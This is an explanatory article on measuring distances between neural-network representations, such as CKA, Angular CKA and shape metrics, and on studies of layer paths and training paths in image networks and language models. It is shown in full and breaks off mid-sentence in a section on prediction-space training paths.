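# Neural networks as paths through representation space: what the geometry of learning says about learned features

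## What a representation is and how the distance between two of them is measured

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are fitted to data. Most networks consist of layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the input, such as the pixels of an image, the next layer computes a new list from that one, and so on until the last layer gives the output. Each number in a list is the activation of one unit. Training changes the weights in many small steps, usually by gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training produces the intermediate lists without anyone choosing them, and much of the difficulty in understanding a trained network is finding out which properties of the input, called features, these lists encode.

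One approach to that problem, borrowed from geometry, treats everything one layer computes on a fixed set of inputs as a single point in a high-dimensional space. The next layer gives another point, and so does the same layer after further training. Joining the points gives a path, which has a length and may have sharp corners. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) proposed looking at a network's layers this way in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*. The same idea applies to checkpoints, the copies of a network that researchers save while it trains. It is harder to determine whether the shape of such a path has anything to do with the meaning of the learned features, and studying that question first requires a definition of distance.

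### The activation matrix

The activations of a layer with $n$ units on the fixed set of $m$ inputs form a matrix $X$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, which is the layer's representation. Row $i$ holds all the activations for input $i$, and column $j$ holds the activations of unit $j$ on every input. Lange and colleagues used 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, compute a grid of values for each of several channels, so $n$ is the grid's height times its width times the number of channels. A representation depends on the set of inputs as well as the layer, so two layers that differ only on images outside the set have identical matrices.

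The word "path" has three uses in this field. A layer path runs through one network from its first layer to its last, with one matrix per layer. A training path follows a network, or one of its layers, over successive checkpoints; for a single layer, each checkpoint gives one matrix. A path can also lie inside a single layer of a trained network, where each point is one row of the matrix, holding the activations for one input or for one token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, stress the difference between the distance separating two inputs within a layer and the distance separating two layers, measured over all inputs together.

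Rows of one matrix share the same units, so the ordinary straight-line distance between them makes sense, but matrices from different layers need a more elaborate measure. A layer could also follow an almost straight path during training and still end up in a state where its inputs lie on a tightly curved surface.

### What should count as no difference

The simplest way to compare two matrices, subtracting one from the other and summing the squared entries, fails for representations because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a layer whose units have been renumbered. Intuitively nothing has changed, yet the subtraction leaves a large remainder. The method also can't compare layers of different widths, because their matrices can't be subtracted entry by entry.

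So a useful distance has to be zero for some pairs of unequal matrices. Mathematicians call a distance *invariant* to a change if the distance between a matrix and its changed version is zero. Invariance to renumbering the units is the least controversial. Most researchers in this area add invariance to shifts (a constant added to a unit's activation on every input), uniform scaling (all activations multiplied by the same positive number) and rotations, which mix the units while keeping all distances and angles between inputs the same. The usual justification is that the next layer can undo any of these changes with a matching change in its own weights, leaving the network's output the same.

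That justification, however, would also require the distance to be invariant to every invertible linear map. If the next layer multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged for *any* invertible matrix $A$, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold and shrinks others to almost nothing. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against requiring this much invariance in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They prove that a measure with this invariance gives the same value for every representation whose rank equals the number of inputs, because some invertible map turns any such matrix into any other. Wide layers often have more units than the test set has images, and such a measure could not distinguish between their representations.

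Their other objection is that the relative size of directions affects what a network learns and when, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most. Rotating the inputs has no such effect if the random initial weights have no preferred direction. Kornblith and colleagues also observe that networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar directions of largest variance, which suggests that size carries information worth keeping. They settle on invariance to rotation and uniform scaling, as does most later work on paths.

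Rotation invariance is still a choice, and it determines which differences between representations can be detected. Under a rotation-invariant distance, a layer that keeps a feature in one unit is at distance zero from a rotated copy that spreads the feature over hundreds of units. Someone who studies single units would want to see that difference, and Williams and colleagues offer a stricter distance that ignores only the numbering of the units. Training paths don't have the correspondence problem that motivated the invariance, because unit 17 at one checkpoint is still unit 17 at the next. If a layer only rotates during training, its representation changes, but a rotation-invariant distance measures the length of its path as zero.

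### From a similarity score to a distance

Kornblith and colleagues get around the problem of matching units by comparing inputs instead. The Gram matrix of a representation is

$$G_X = XX^\top,$$

an $m \times m$ table whose entry $(i,j)$ is the inner product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. It has the same size whatever the width of the layer. A rotation $R$ of the units drops out, because $(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. To remove shifts, subtract each unit's mean, which amounts to replacing $G_X$ by $HG_XH$ with $H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. To remove scale, divide by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries:

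$$\tilde G_X = \frac{HG_XH}{\lVert HG_XH\rVert_F}.$$

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the inner product of two such tables, the sum of the products of matching entries:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \langle \tilde G_X, \tilde G_Y\rangle_F .$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1. When the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero, it equals $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 / (\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F)$, where the numerator is the sum of the squared inner products of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still lists CKA among the most widely used similarity measures. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why models forget less under one kind of further training than under another, describes a variant that keeps only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both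 representations, so it compares local structure and ignores the broad arrangement.

CKA is a similarity, high when things are alike. For a path one needs a distance, and in particular a *metric*. A metric $d$ is zero exactly when two representations count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(X,Y) \le d(X,Z) + d(Z,Y).$$

The triangle inequality means that a detour through $Z$ is never shorter than going straight. Without this rule, the length of a path means very little. The quantity $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ breaks it. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so a small step of angle $\theta$ has a length of about $\theta^2/2$, which makes small steps count for far too little. Suppose a direct path across 90 degrees is cut into ten steps of 9 degrees. Each step has length $1 - \cos 9° \approx 0.012$, for a total of 0.12, while the direct distance between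 the endpoints is 1. With a hundred steps, the total falls to 0.012. Training would therefore appear shorter if checkpoints were saved more often.

The remedy is to use the angle itself:

$$d(X,Y) = \arccos\big(\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\big).$$

Williams and colleagues introduced this distance, and Lange and colleagues named it Angular CKA. Every $\tilde G_X$ has norm 1, so all representations lie on a sphere in the space of $m \times m$ matrices, and the angle between two of them is the length of the shortest arc connecting them. These arc lengths satisfy the triangle inequality. Because the inner product of two Gram matrices is never negative, no two representations can be more than 90 degrees apart.

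Violations of the triangle inequality also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues tested a related score, one minus the average correlation between two representations after alignment. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs took part in at least one violation. Among image networks from a large public collection, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs did. The researchers had expected violations where many representations lie close together, because the score and the angle diverge most there. This concern applies to successive checkpoints of one network, whose representations are very close together.

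Lange and colleagues also require the metric to be rectifiable, which means that the distance between two points equals the length of the shortest path joining them, or the limit of the lengths of ever shorter paths if there is no shortest one. This excludes some valid metrics, such as the one where $d$ is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others. Under that metric, no point lies between two others, and every path of twenty steps between non-equivalent representations has length 20, wherever it goes. Angular CKA is rectifiable.

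The main alternative, the Procrustes shape distance, keeps the activation matrices and looks for the best alignment. Subtract each unit's mean, scale the matrix to norm 1, add columns of zeros if one layer is narrower, and call the results $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The angular form of the distance is

$$\theta(X,Y) = \min_{Q} \arccos \langle \tilde X, \tilde Y Q\rangle_F ,$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections. There is also a Euclidean form, $\min_Q \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F$ for centred matrices, which is sensitive to scale unless one normalizes first. Both have an exact solution. At the best alignment, the inner product equals the sum of the singular values of $\tilde X^\top \tilde Y$, which measure how strongly the two layers covary along matched directions. CKA adds up the *squares* of such values. Squaring makes the strong directions dominate, and much of the practical difference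 between the two distances comes from there. (The Euclidean shape distance also equals the Bures distance between the two Gram matrices, a measure that quantum information theory uses too.)

All of these are estimated from a finite set of inputs. Lange and colleagues found that the standard estimate of CKA has a bias that shrinks only as $1/m$, so removing it would take an impractical number of inputs. Part of the problem is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which compares each input with itself. In a very wide layer, the diagonal can outweigh the other entries and make unrelated layers look alike. Their version uses only the entries below the diagonal, and its bias shrinks as $1/m^2$. Shape distances can also require many inputs. Williams and colleagues report that the estimate of one such distance, which treats every position in the image as a separate unit, was still rising when they used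 all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

### Length, turns and detours

With a metric in hand the rest of the vocabulary follows quickly. Let $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T$ be the representations along a path. The path length is

$$L = d(X_0,X_1) + d(X_1,X_2) + \dots + d(X_{T-1},X_T),$$

the displacement is $D = d(X_0,X_T)$, and the tortuosity is $L/D$. The triangle inequality guarantees that $L \ge D$, so tortuosity is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for a direct route. If a path returns to its starting point, $D$ is zero and the ratio has no value. Adding a checkpoint between two existing ones can lengthen the path but never shorten it, which means that a path length from a few checkpoints is a lower bound, and that tortuosities from runs with very different saving schedules are not comparable.

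A geodesic is the shortest path between two points. For Angular CKA it is an arc of a great circle on the sphere. If $\Omega$ is the distance from $X$ to $Y$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along is

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tilde G_X + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tilde G_Y ,$$

a weighted mixture of the two Gram matrices. Halfway along, the weights are equal.

The angle between two arrows at a point $Y$ measures how sharply the path turns there. One arrow points back along the sphere to the previous point $X$, and the other points ahead to the next point $Z$. The angle is 180 degrees when the path goes straight on, 90 degrees at a right-angled corner, and 0 degrees when the path doubles back on itself. For Angular CKA, the arrow from $Y$ towards $Z$ is the part of $\tilde G_Z$ perpendicular to $\tilde G_Y$, which is $\tilde G_Z - \tilde G_Y\langle \tilde G_Y,\tilde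 G_Z\rangle_F$, scaled to length 1.

### An example with four inputs

All of this fits into a case small enough to work by hand. Take four pictures of a square: large red, large blue, small red, small blue. Consider a layer with a single unit, and three things the unit might compute:

$$a = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad b = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad c = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Unit $a$ encodes size, unit $b$ encodes colour, and unit $c$ encodes a combination of the two, which is positive for large red and small blue and negative for large blue and small red. Each has mean zero and length 1. For one-unit representations like these, CKA is the squared inner product. Since $a$, $b$ and $c$ are orthogonal, every pair has CKA 0 and lies 90 degrees apart.

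Now let training carry the layer from size to colour, with one checkpoint in between. The table shows three possible intermediate states.

| State at the middle checkpoint | Path length (Angular CKA) | Tortuosity (Angular CKA) | Angle at the middle (Angular CKA) | Tortuosity (shape distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units side by side, $a$ and $b$ | 45° + 45° = 90° | 1 | 180° | 1 |
| One unit computing $a+b$ | 60° + 60° = 120° | 1.33 | 109° | 1 |
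| One unit computing $c$ | 90° + 90° = 180° | 2 | 90° | 2 |

When both units are present at equal strength, the Gram matrix is $aa^\top + bb^\top$. Its norm is $\sqrt2$ and its inner product with $aa^\top$ is 1, so the angle between the two is $\arccos(1/\sqrt2) = 45$ degrees. This is the midpoint of the geodesic, and the path is direct. A layer that drops size, learns the combination, drops that too and then learns colour travels twice as far as it needs to.

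As the middle row of the table shows, a winding path may reflect wandering, a limit on what the layer can hold, or just the metric. A layer with one unit cannot contain $a$ and $b$ side by side, so it cannot follow the Angular CKA geodesic. Its smoothest option is to turn gradually from $a$ to $b$, passing through their sum. With one intermediate checkpoint, this path has an Angular CKA length of 120 degrees. As more checkpoints are added, the length rises towards 127 degrees and the tortuosity towards 1.41. Under the angular shape distance, the same turn is already a shortest path, with tortuosity 1 however many checkpoints there are.

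The example also shows that length and tortuosity don't identify which feature a layer has learned. Colour and the combination are equally far from size. If training had ended at $c$ instead of $b$, and passed through the corresponding intermediate states, every number in the table would be the same. Yet a unit that responds to colour has learned something quite different from a unit that responds to "large red or small blue". Finding out which feature the layer acquired requires a landmark whose meaning is already known. For instance, one can write the colour labels as a one-column matrix and measure the layer's distance from it.

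### What a small distance guarantees

We can infer little about content from a large distance, but a small distance limits how much the content can have changed. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) work out this limit in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start from decoding, which means training a linear readout to recover some quantity from a layer's activations. If a linear readout can recover a quantity, the next layer can easily access it too, because that layer begins with a linear operation.

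Let $z$ be a target with one number per input, and let the columns of $X$ have mean zero. A linear readout is a weighted sum of units, $Xw$. Choose the weights to maximize the overlap of the readout with the target, minus a penalty on large weights:

$$\tfrac{1}{m}\, z^\top X w - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The best weights are $w^* = X^\top z/(m\lambda)$, so the readout is $Xw^* = XX^\top z/(m\lambda)$, which is the Gram matrix $G_X = XX^\top$ applied to the target, up to a constant. If a second representation $Y$ is fitted to the same target, the inner product of the two readouts is proportional to $z^\top G_X G_Y z$. Its average over many targets whose values at different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance is proportional to the trace of $G_XG_Y$, which for centred data is the numerator of CKA. Dividing this average by the geometric mean of the corresponding averages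 for each representation with itself gives CKA exactly.

A CKA score is thus the normalized average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers. An Angular CKA distance of 10 degrees means an average agreement of $\cos 10° \approx 0.985$. In the four-picture example, the layer with $a$ alone and the layer with $a$ and $b$ are 45 degrees apart, so their average agreement is 0.71. Their readouts for size agree perfectly, but the layer with $a$ alone has no readout for colour.

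The average in the theorem is taken over targets that are closer to random labellings of the inputs than to anything a person would call a feature. Size and colour have no special status among them. Harvey and colleagues sketch a version with smoother targets, in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. They also give formulas for the individual targets on which two layers agree most and least. Published path measurements mostly use plain CKA or a shape distance, without these refinements.

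The readout in the theorem is also an unusual one. Its penalty falls on the weights alone, so a feature that a layer holds weakly yields a faint readout and contributes almost nothing to the average. Suppose two layers both encode size in a unit of strength 10. One of them encodes colour in a second unit of strength 1, and the other encodes the combination $c$ there instead. Ordinary linear regression recovers colour perfectly from the one layer and not at all from the other. Their Angular CKA distance is 0.8 degrees. The angular shape distance between them is 8 degrees. If one first rescales all directions within each layer to equal variance, and so makes the distance invariant to every invertible linear map, it comes to 60 degrees. The data are the same in all three calculations, and only the decision about what to disregard has changed. (The same blind spot gives anyone who wants to manipulate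 a CKA score a place to start.)

Harvey and colleagues prove a general relation of this kind between shape distance and decoding. Scale both Gram matrices so that their diagonals sum to 1. Let $P$ be the Euclidean shape distance and $D$ the typical distance between the two readouts (the root of the average squared distance). Then

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R},$$

where $R$, the participation ratio, counts roughly how many directions the difference between the two Gram matrices is spread over. Under this scaling $R$ is at least 2. It follows that $D^2 \le 2P^2$, so a shape distance of 0.1 forces the readouts to within about 0.14 of each other on average.

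The converse holds only when $R$ is small. If two layers have no direction in common and each has its variance spread evenly over 50 directions, their shape distance is $\sqrt2$, the maximum, but $D$ is only 0.2. This is because each layer's readout of any one target is so faint that even unrelated readouts are close to zero, and therefore to each other. The normalization in CKA corrects for this particular case and puts the two layers at 90 degrees.

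For training paths, the difference between the two distances matters most when a feature is just emerging. Suppose a colour unit grows in the layer that encodes only size. When the new unit is a tenth as strong as the old one, regression can already recover colour from the layer without error, because these four inputs contain no noise. By then the layer has moved 5.7 degrees in angular shape distance and 0.6 degrees in Angular CKA. Both distances reach 45 degrees when the two units are equally strong.

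## The layers of a network as steps along a path

Lange and colleagues started from the hypothesis that each layer reformats the information it receives so that the result lies closer to the desired output. An image network starts with pixels, where no simple rule separates cats from trucks, and ends with a score for every class. If the hypothesis holds, the distance to the correct answers should shrink from layer to layer, and the path through the layers should run fairly straight towards them.

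### Pixels, layers and labels on one sphere

Testing this requires putting the pixels and the correct answers in the same space as the layers. Each CIFAR-10 image becomes a row of 3,072 pixel values, and its label becomes a row of ten numbers, with a 1 for the right class and 0s elsewhere. Angular CKA compares only Gram matrices, and the Gram matrix of the labels has a 1 for each pair of images from the same class and a 0 otherwise. A layer at distance zero from the labels would therefore give all images of cats identical activations and place the ten classes the same distance apart.

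Most of the networks were ResNets (residual networks), which group layers into blocks and add the output of each block to its input. Lange and colleagues counted each block as one step. They also included VGG networks, an older design without these additive connections.

To find out how much of a step goes in the right direction, they draw the geodesic from the current layer to the labels and look for the point on it nearest to the next layer. The distance from the current layer to that point is the step's *progress*. The distance from that point to the next layer is its *deviation*. They compute both numerically, but for Angular CKA the three points also form a right-angled triangle on the sphere. If the step has length $s$ and leaves at an angle $\varphi$ from the geodesic, then its progress $p$ and deviation $q$ satisfy

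$$\tan p = \tan s\,\cos\varphi, \qquad \sin q = \sin s\,\sin\varphi .$$

In the 2022 preprint, Lange and colleagues report about 0.3 radians of deviation for every 0.1 radians of progress in both ResNets and VGG networks, or about 17 degrees sideways for every 6 degrees forward. A step with these proportions is about 18 degrees long and points about 72 degrees away from the direct path to the labels.

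The sideways part of a step reduces progress more when the layer is close to the labels. A layer at distance $D$ from the labels ends up at a distance $D'$ with $\cos D' = \cos(D-p)\cos q$. From 80 degrees away, the step above brings the layer to 75 degrees, with less than one degree of progress lost to the sideways part. From 30 degrees away, the same step brings it only to 29.4 degrees. The trained networks made only slight progress in their early layers and much more in the last few.

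### What the networks did

For the 2023 paper, Lange and colleagues trained ResNets with 14 to 164 layers and 16 to 160 channels, along with four VGG networks. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 from five random seeds, and average test accuracies ranged from 91 to 95 percent.

To compare the networks' paths, they measured the distances between layers within and across networks, arranged the layers on a 20-dimensional sphere that preserves these distances as well as possible, and plotted the two main directions of variation. In the plot, all the networks take nearly the same path, which moves away from the geodesic between pixels and labels and then back towards the labels. To test whether any image network would do this, whatever its task, they trained similar networks on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and showed them the CIFAR-10 test images. The paths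 of these networks diverged from those of the first set.

The fork shows that networks can look different in this picture, which makes the agreement on CIFAR-10 more interesting. I would not conclude much more from it.

All the paths start from the same pixels, so they would begin together even if the networks shared no early processing. The paths may later diverge partly because the TinyImageNet networks were given unfamiliar images, enlarged from 32 to 64 pixels a side.

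The other measurements do not depend on a two-dimensional picture. Training lengthens the steps, most of all in shallow networks. Larger weights alone can't explain this, because Angular CKA ignores scale. Deeper networks have shorter steps on average, though even the deepest have a few steps as long as those in shallow networks. Wider ResNets make more progress per step and deviate less.

In the preprint, Lange and colleagues also tracked the layer path of one 14-layer ResNet during training, recording it every ten batches during the first pass through the data. Before training, successive layers moved away from the pixels without getting closer to the labels. They began to get closer after a few training steps, and layers that pointed towards the labels emerged later.

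### Right-angled turns

Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the path, because the training objective should push every layer towards the same labels. Instead, the angles between successive steps started slightly above 90 degrees and clustered around 90 degrees as training went on. In wide, shallow networks, the turns became noticeably sharper. The angular shape distance and a third metric gave similar results. The 2023 paper left out the third metric because it needs an artificial correction to handle the repeated rows in a label matrix.

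Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so right angles might just indicate a lack of structure. Lange and colleagues point out that this does not explain why the path is straighter before training. The angles between neighbouring steps also do not determine the overall route. Someone climbing a staircase and someone walking around a city block both turn 90 degrees each time, but the climber keeps getting further from the start while the walker returns to it.

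*Residual Alignment* (2024) reports something that looks like the opposite. In ResNets that generalize well, the successive activations for a single input lie at equal intervals along a straight line. This concerns one input at a time, while Angular CKA compares whole sets of inputs, but the difference in viewpoint is not enough to reconcile the findings. If every input moved in equal steps along its own line, the activation matrix after $\ell$ blocks would be $X + \ell V$, and its Gram matrix would be

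$$XX^\top + \ell\,(XV^\top + VX^\top) + \ell^2\, VV^\top .$$

A smooth quadratic curve like this can have a few sharp turns at most, not one at every block. Either the lines are only roughly straight, or the two groups' networks behave differently.

### The bias from too few images

The accuracy of an angle depends on the Gram matrices used to compute it. For the preprint, Lange and colleagues checked their sample size by drawing 1,000 images several times and looking at how much the results varied. This check can reveal random variation between samples, but not an error that all the samples share, such as the bias of the standard CKA estimate.

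Take two layers of $n$ units, all of them independent random noise. The layers have nothing in common, so they should be 90 degrees apart. On $m$ images, however, the standard estimate of CKA comes out near $n/(n+m)$. The diagonal entries of both Gram matrices are about $n$, while the other entries are only around $\sqrt n$ in size. The early layers of the narrowest ResNets have $32 \times 32 \times 16 = 16{,}384$ units. With 1,000 images, two noise layers of this width would get a CKA of 0.94 and appear to be 20 degrees apart. All 10,000 test images would raise that only to 52 degrees. (Units in real layers are correlated, which makes the error smaller.)

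The corrected version from the 2023 paper leaves out the diagonal. This lowers the estimate for the two noise layers to about $n/(n+m^2)$, or 0.016 for 1,000 images, which puts them 89 degrees apart. An older estimator is unbiased, but it cannot be written as an inner product of two vectors, so it provides no sphere on which to measure angles. Lange and colleagues prove the error rate of their estimator by subtracting the older one from it and showing that the terms of order $1/m$ cancel. With the corrected version, the turns stayed close to 90 degrees. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how sensitive training is to its starting conditions, uses the same correction.

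### Why the path is indirect

Lange and colleagues consider three explanations for the detours. The metric may be wrong, and the networks may be taking short paths under some other distance. The networks may be inefficient, which one could test by penalizing path length during training and seeing whether accuracy falls. Or the architecture may rule out the direct route, because no setting of a block's weights moves the representation along the geodesic. Training paths can be indirect too, and *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) does not claim that shorter ones are always preferable.

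They think the architecture must be at least part of the answer, since the space generally has more dimensions than a block has weights. With 1,000 images, the space has 499,499 dimensions. A block with two 3-by-3 convolutions over 16 channels has 4,608 weights, so it can move in only a small fraction of the possible directions. This account fits the smaller deviation of wider networks, but it fits the turns less well. With 160 channels, the same kind of block has 460,800 weights, almost as many as the space has dimensions, yet the networks in which training sharpened the turns were the wide, shallow ones.

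The possibility of a wrong metric is a more fundamental problem, because the whole proposal rests on the intuition that two representations are far apart when the function between them is complex. Lange and colleagues concede that their distances may not measure complexity, since a function and its inverse can differ in complexity while a metric has to assign the same distance in both directions. The four pictures of squares show how large this difference can be. Dropping the colour unit turns a layer with one unit for size and one for colour into a layer with size alone, but no function can reverse this, because large red and large blue now have the same activation. Angular CKA gives 45 degrees in both directions. In the preprint, Lange and colleagues mention Finsler geometry as a possible solution, because it keeps shortest paths and angles but allows the distance from A to B to differ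 from the distance from B to A.

### Paths of least weight

Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, measures how hard a transformation is by the size of the weights it requires. Many training methods penalize the sum of the squared weights. The *representation cost* of a function is the smallest such sum with which a network of $L$ layers can compute it. One can then think of the hidden layers as a path from input to output that keeps this sum as low as possible. Jacot calls the limit of such paths in very deep networks a *representation geodesic*.

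The smallest sum of squared weights that turns one representation into another can differ from the smallest sum that reverses the change. A two-layer linear network that multiplies a number by 4 minimizes this sum by doubling twice, which gives $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. To divide by 4, it halves twice, which gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Angular CKA ignores scale, so it assigns both changes a distance of zero.

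Carrying information forward also costs something, even if nothing happens to it. Copying one number through a linear layer takes a weight of 1, so keeping $k$ independent numbers over $L$ layers costs $kL$. Jacot shows that the cost of a nonlinear function $f$ in a deep, fully connected network has a similar form:

$$R(f;L) = L\,R^{(0)}(f) + R^{(1)}(f) + \tfrac1L R^{(2)}(f) + O(L^{-2}).$$

He conjectures that $R^{(0)}$ is the smallest number of dimensions into which one can compress the data and still compute $f$. The next term, $R^{(1)}$, penalizes irregular functions. In a deep network the first term dominates, and the total is smallest when the network compresses the data within a few layers, keeps it compressed through most of the remaining layers, and expands it at the end if the output requires it.

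Jacot proves that when the total weight is close to this minimum, most weight matrices have $k$ singular values near 1 and the rest near 0. But he also gives a function for which the hidden representations diverge as depth grows, so he needs a further condition to prove that the representations in most layers have only about $k$ dimensions. Large learning rates favour this condition. In an experiment with a task that depends on only two quantities, a 25-layer network learned a two-dimensional representation.

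In the limit of infinite depth, these paths jump, so no metric that adds up small local steps can describe them. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (Jacot and Kaiser, 2024) studies a variant of ResNets in which the path is continuous. The objective has one term that favours a straight line from input to output and another that favours low-dimensional representations. As depth increases, the second term dominates, and the path that minimizes the objective makes a large detour through a low-dimensional region.

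So a path that looks needlessly long on the Angular CKA sphere may be economical in weights. But the theory does not predict the paths that Lange and colleagues measured. It implies that representations change quickly, then barely change over many layers, then change quickly again, whereas the changes in the preprint's ResNets are spread fairly evenly over their depth. The theory also does not explain why the path would turn at a right angle at every block.

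### Layer paths in language models

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) applied the idea of a layer path to transformers, the architecture of most current language models, but they defined the path differently. They averaged the activations over the tokens of one prompt to get one point per layer, and measured ordinary straight-line distances between these points. Each prompt has its own path, and rotating or rescaling a layer's activations changes it.

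They compute five quantities:

- the length of the path;
- its curvature, meaning the average angle by which it turns between steps, with 0 for a straight line;
- a convergence index, which is the average distance from prompts of one category to all others, minus the average distance within the category;
- the cosine similarity between the activations of neighbouring layers;
- stability, the cosine similarity between a prompt and a slightly reworded version at the same layer.

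The 150 prompts fall into five equal groups: words from three categories (animals, vehicles, emotions), small rewordings such as "cat" and "a cat", analogies, short chains of reasoning, and ambiguous words in two contexts. The three models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

| | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| Peak convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
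| Same, with shuffled category labels | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average turn, reasoning prompts | 45° | 48° | 41° |
| Average turn, rewordings | 18° | 17° | 15° |
| Layers where convergence peaks | 9–10 | 17–19 | 23–24 |
| First layer of the last "phase" | 10 | 17 | 22 |

The convergence result is the most solid, because it disappears when the category labels are shuffled. Prompt length could also explain the larger turns on reasoning prompts, which Pandey and colleagues interpret as a sign of harder computation. The reasoning prompts are whole sentences, while the rewordings are a few words long, and averaging over more tokens could by itself affect the path. The difference between groups almost disappears in an untrained network, so any effect of length must depend on training. A trained network could still handle long prompts differently from short ones, and only prompts of matched length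 could separate that effect from difficulty.

The numbers for ambiguous words need clarification before anyone relies on them. According to the text, the two meanings of a word end up 5.6 times as far apart in GPT-2 as they started, but the reported distances, 0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end, have a ratio of 6.1. The caption of the corresponding plot gives the ratio as 6.5 and its source as "mock data".

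Pandey and colleagues also claim that all three models process text in the same three phases: encoding, elaboration and output preparation. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third. They describe the boundaries between phases as consistent across architectures, but they define these boundaries as one quarter and three quarters of the way through each network, so the boundaries would be consistent whatever the data.

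Their controls don't establish that there are three phases. An untrained network has a similarity above 0.92 at every layer, so training does create the uneven profile, but the profile could still have two, three or five parts, or change gradually. They also repeat the plots with other projection methods, but this doesn't test the similarity, which they compute without any projection. They place the convergence of related words in the elaboration phase, yet by their own boundaries it peaks during output preparation in TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. To support three phases, they would have to estimate the breakpoints from each model's data and show that two breakpoints fit better than one, three or a smooth curve.

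## Training paths measured by what networks predict

Classifiers trained on the same task have outputs with the same order and meaning, unlike their hidden units. In every network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the fourth output is the probability that the image shows a cat. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) used these shared outputs to track thousands of different networks through training in the same space.

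### From predictions to a distance

A network with weights $w$ assigns the probability $p_w^n(c)$ to class $c$ for image $n$. For $N$ images and $C$ classes, the full list of these probabilities is a point in *prediction space*. The probabilities for each image add up to 1, so the space has $N(C-1)$ dimensions, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues mark two points in this space, *ignorance*, where every class has probability $1/C$ on every image, and the *truth*, where the correct class always has probability 1. Networks usually start close to ignorance, and successful training brings them close to the truth.

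The distance between two networks $u$ and $v$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

$$d_B(u,v) = -\frac1N \sum_{n} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)} .$$

The inner sum is the overlap between the two networks' probabilities for one image. It equals 1 when the probabilities are identical and 0 when the networks put all their probability on different classes. The overlap between ignorance and the truth is $\sqrt{1/10}$ on every image, which gives a distance of 1.15. The distance from any network to the truth is half its cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimizes, so plotting this distance during training gives the familiar loss curve at half scale. The space also shows how far apart two networks with the same loss are, which the loss curve does not.

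The distance uses a logarithm because there are so many images. If two networks overlap by 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the overlap of their joint predictions is $0.99^{50{,}000}$, or about $10^{-218}$. A distance computed directly from this product would make them, and almost every other pair, look completely different. Averaging the logarithms of the overlaps instead puts the two networks about 0.01 apart. In *Visualizing probabilistic models*, Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018) derived the same distance, up to a constant, with a trick from statistical physics. They imagined several independent copies of the data, divided the distance by the number of copies, and let that number go to zero.

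Like $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, however, the Bhattacharyya distance violates the triangle inequality, so summing it along a path does not give a meaningful length. Mao and colleagues instead compare paths point by point.

### Comparing paths at equal progress

A point-by-point comparison needs a rule for which points to compare. If one network follows the same route as another at twice the speed, the two will be far apart at most checkpoints even though their paths are identical.

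Mao and colleagues replace training time with *progress*. For each image, the square roots of the $C$ probabilities form a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The geodesic from ignorance to the truth moves every image along its own arc at the same rate. With ten classes, each arc is 71.6 degrees long. If $p_\alpha$ denotes the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the geodesic, the progress of a network is the fraction at which the average angle between them is smallest:

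$$s_w = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\alpha\in[0,1]} \frac1N\sum_n \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_w^n(c)\,p_\alpha^n(c)} .$$

(Lange and colleagues used the word "progress" for the useful part of a single step. Here it means a position between start and finish.) The distance between two training paths is then their average Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress, with interpolated points between the saved checkpoints:

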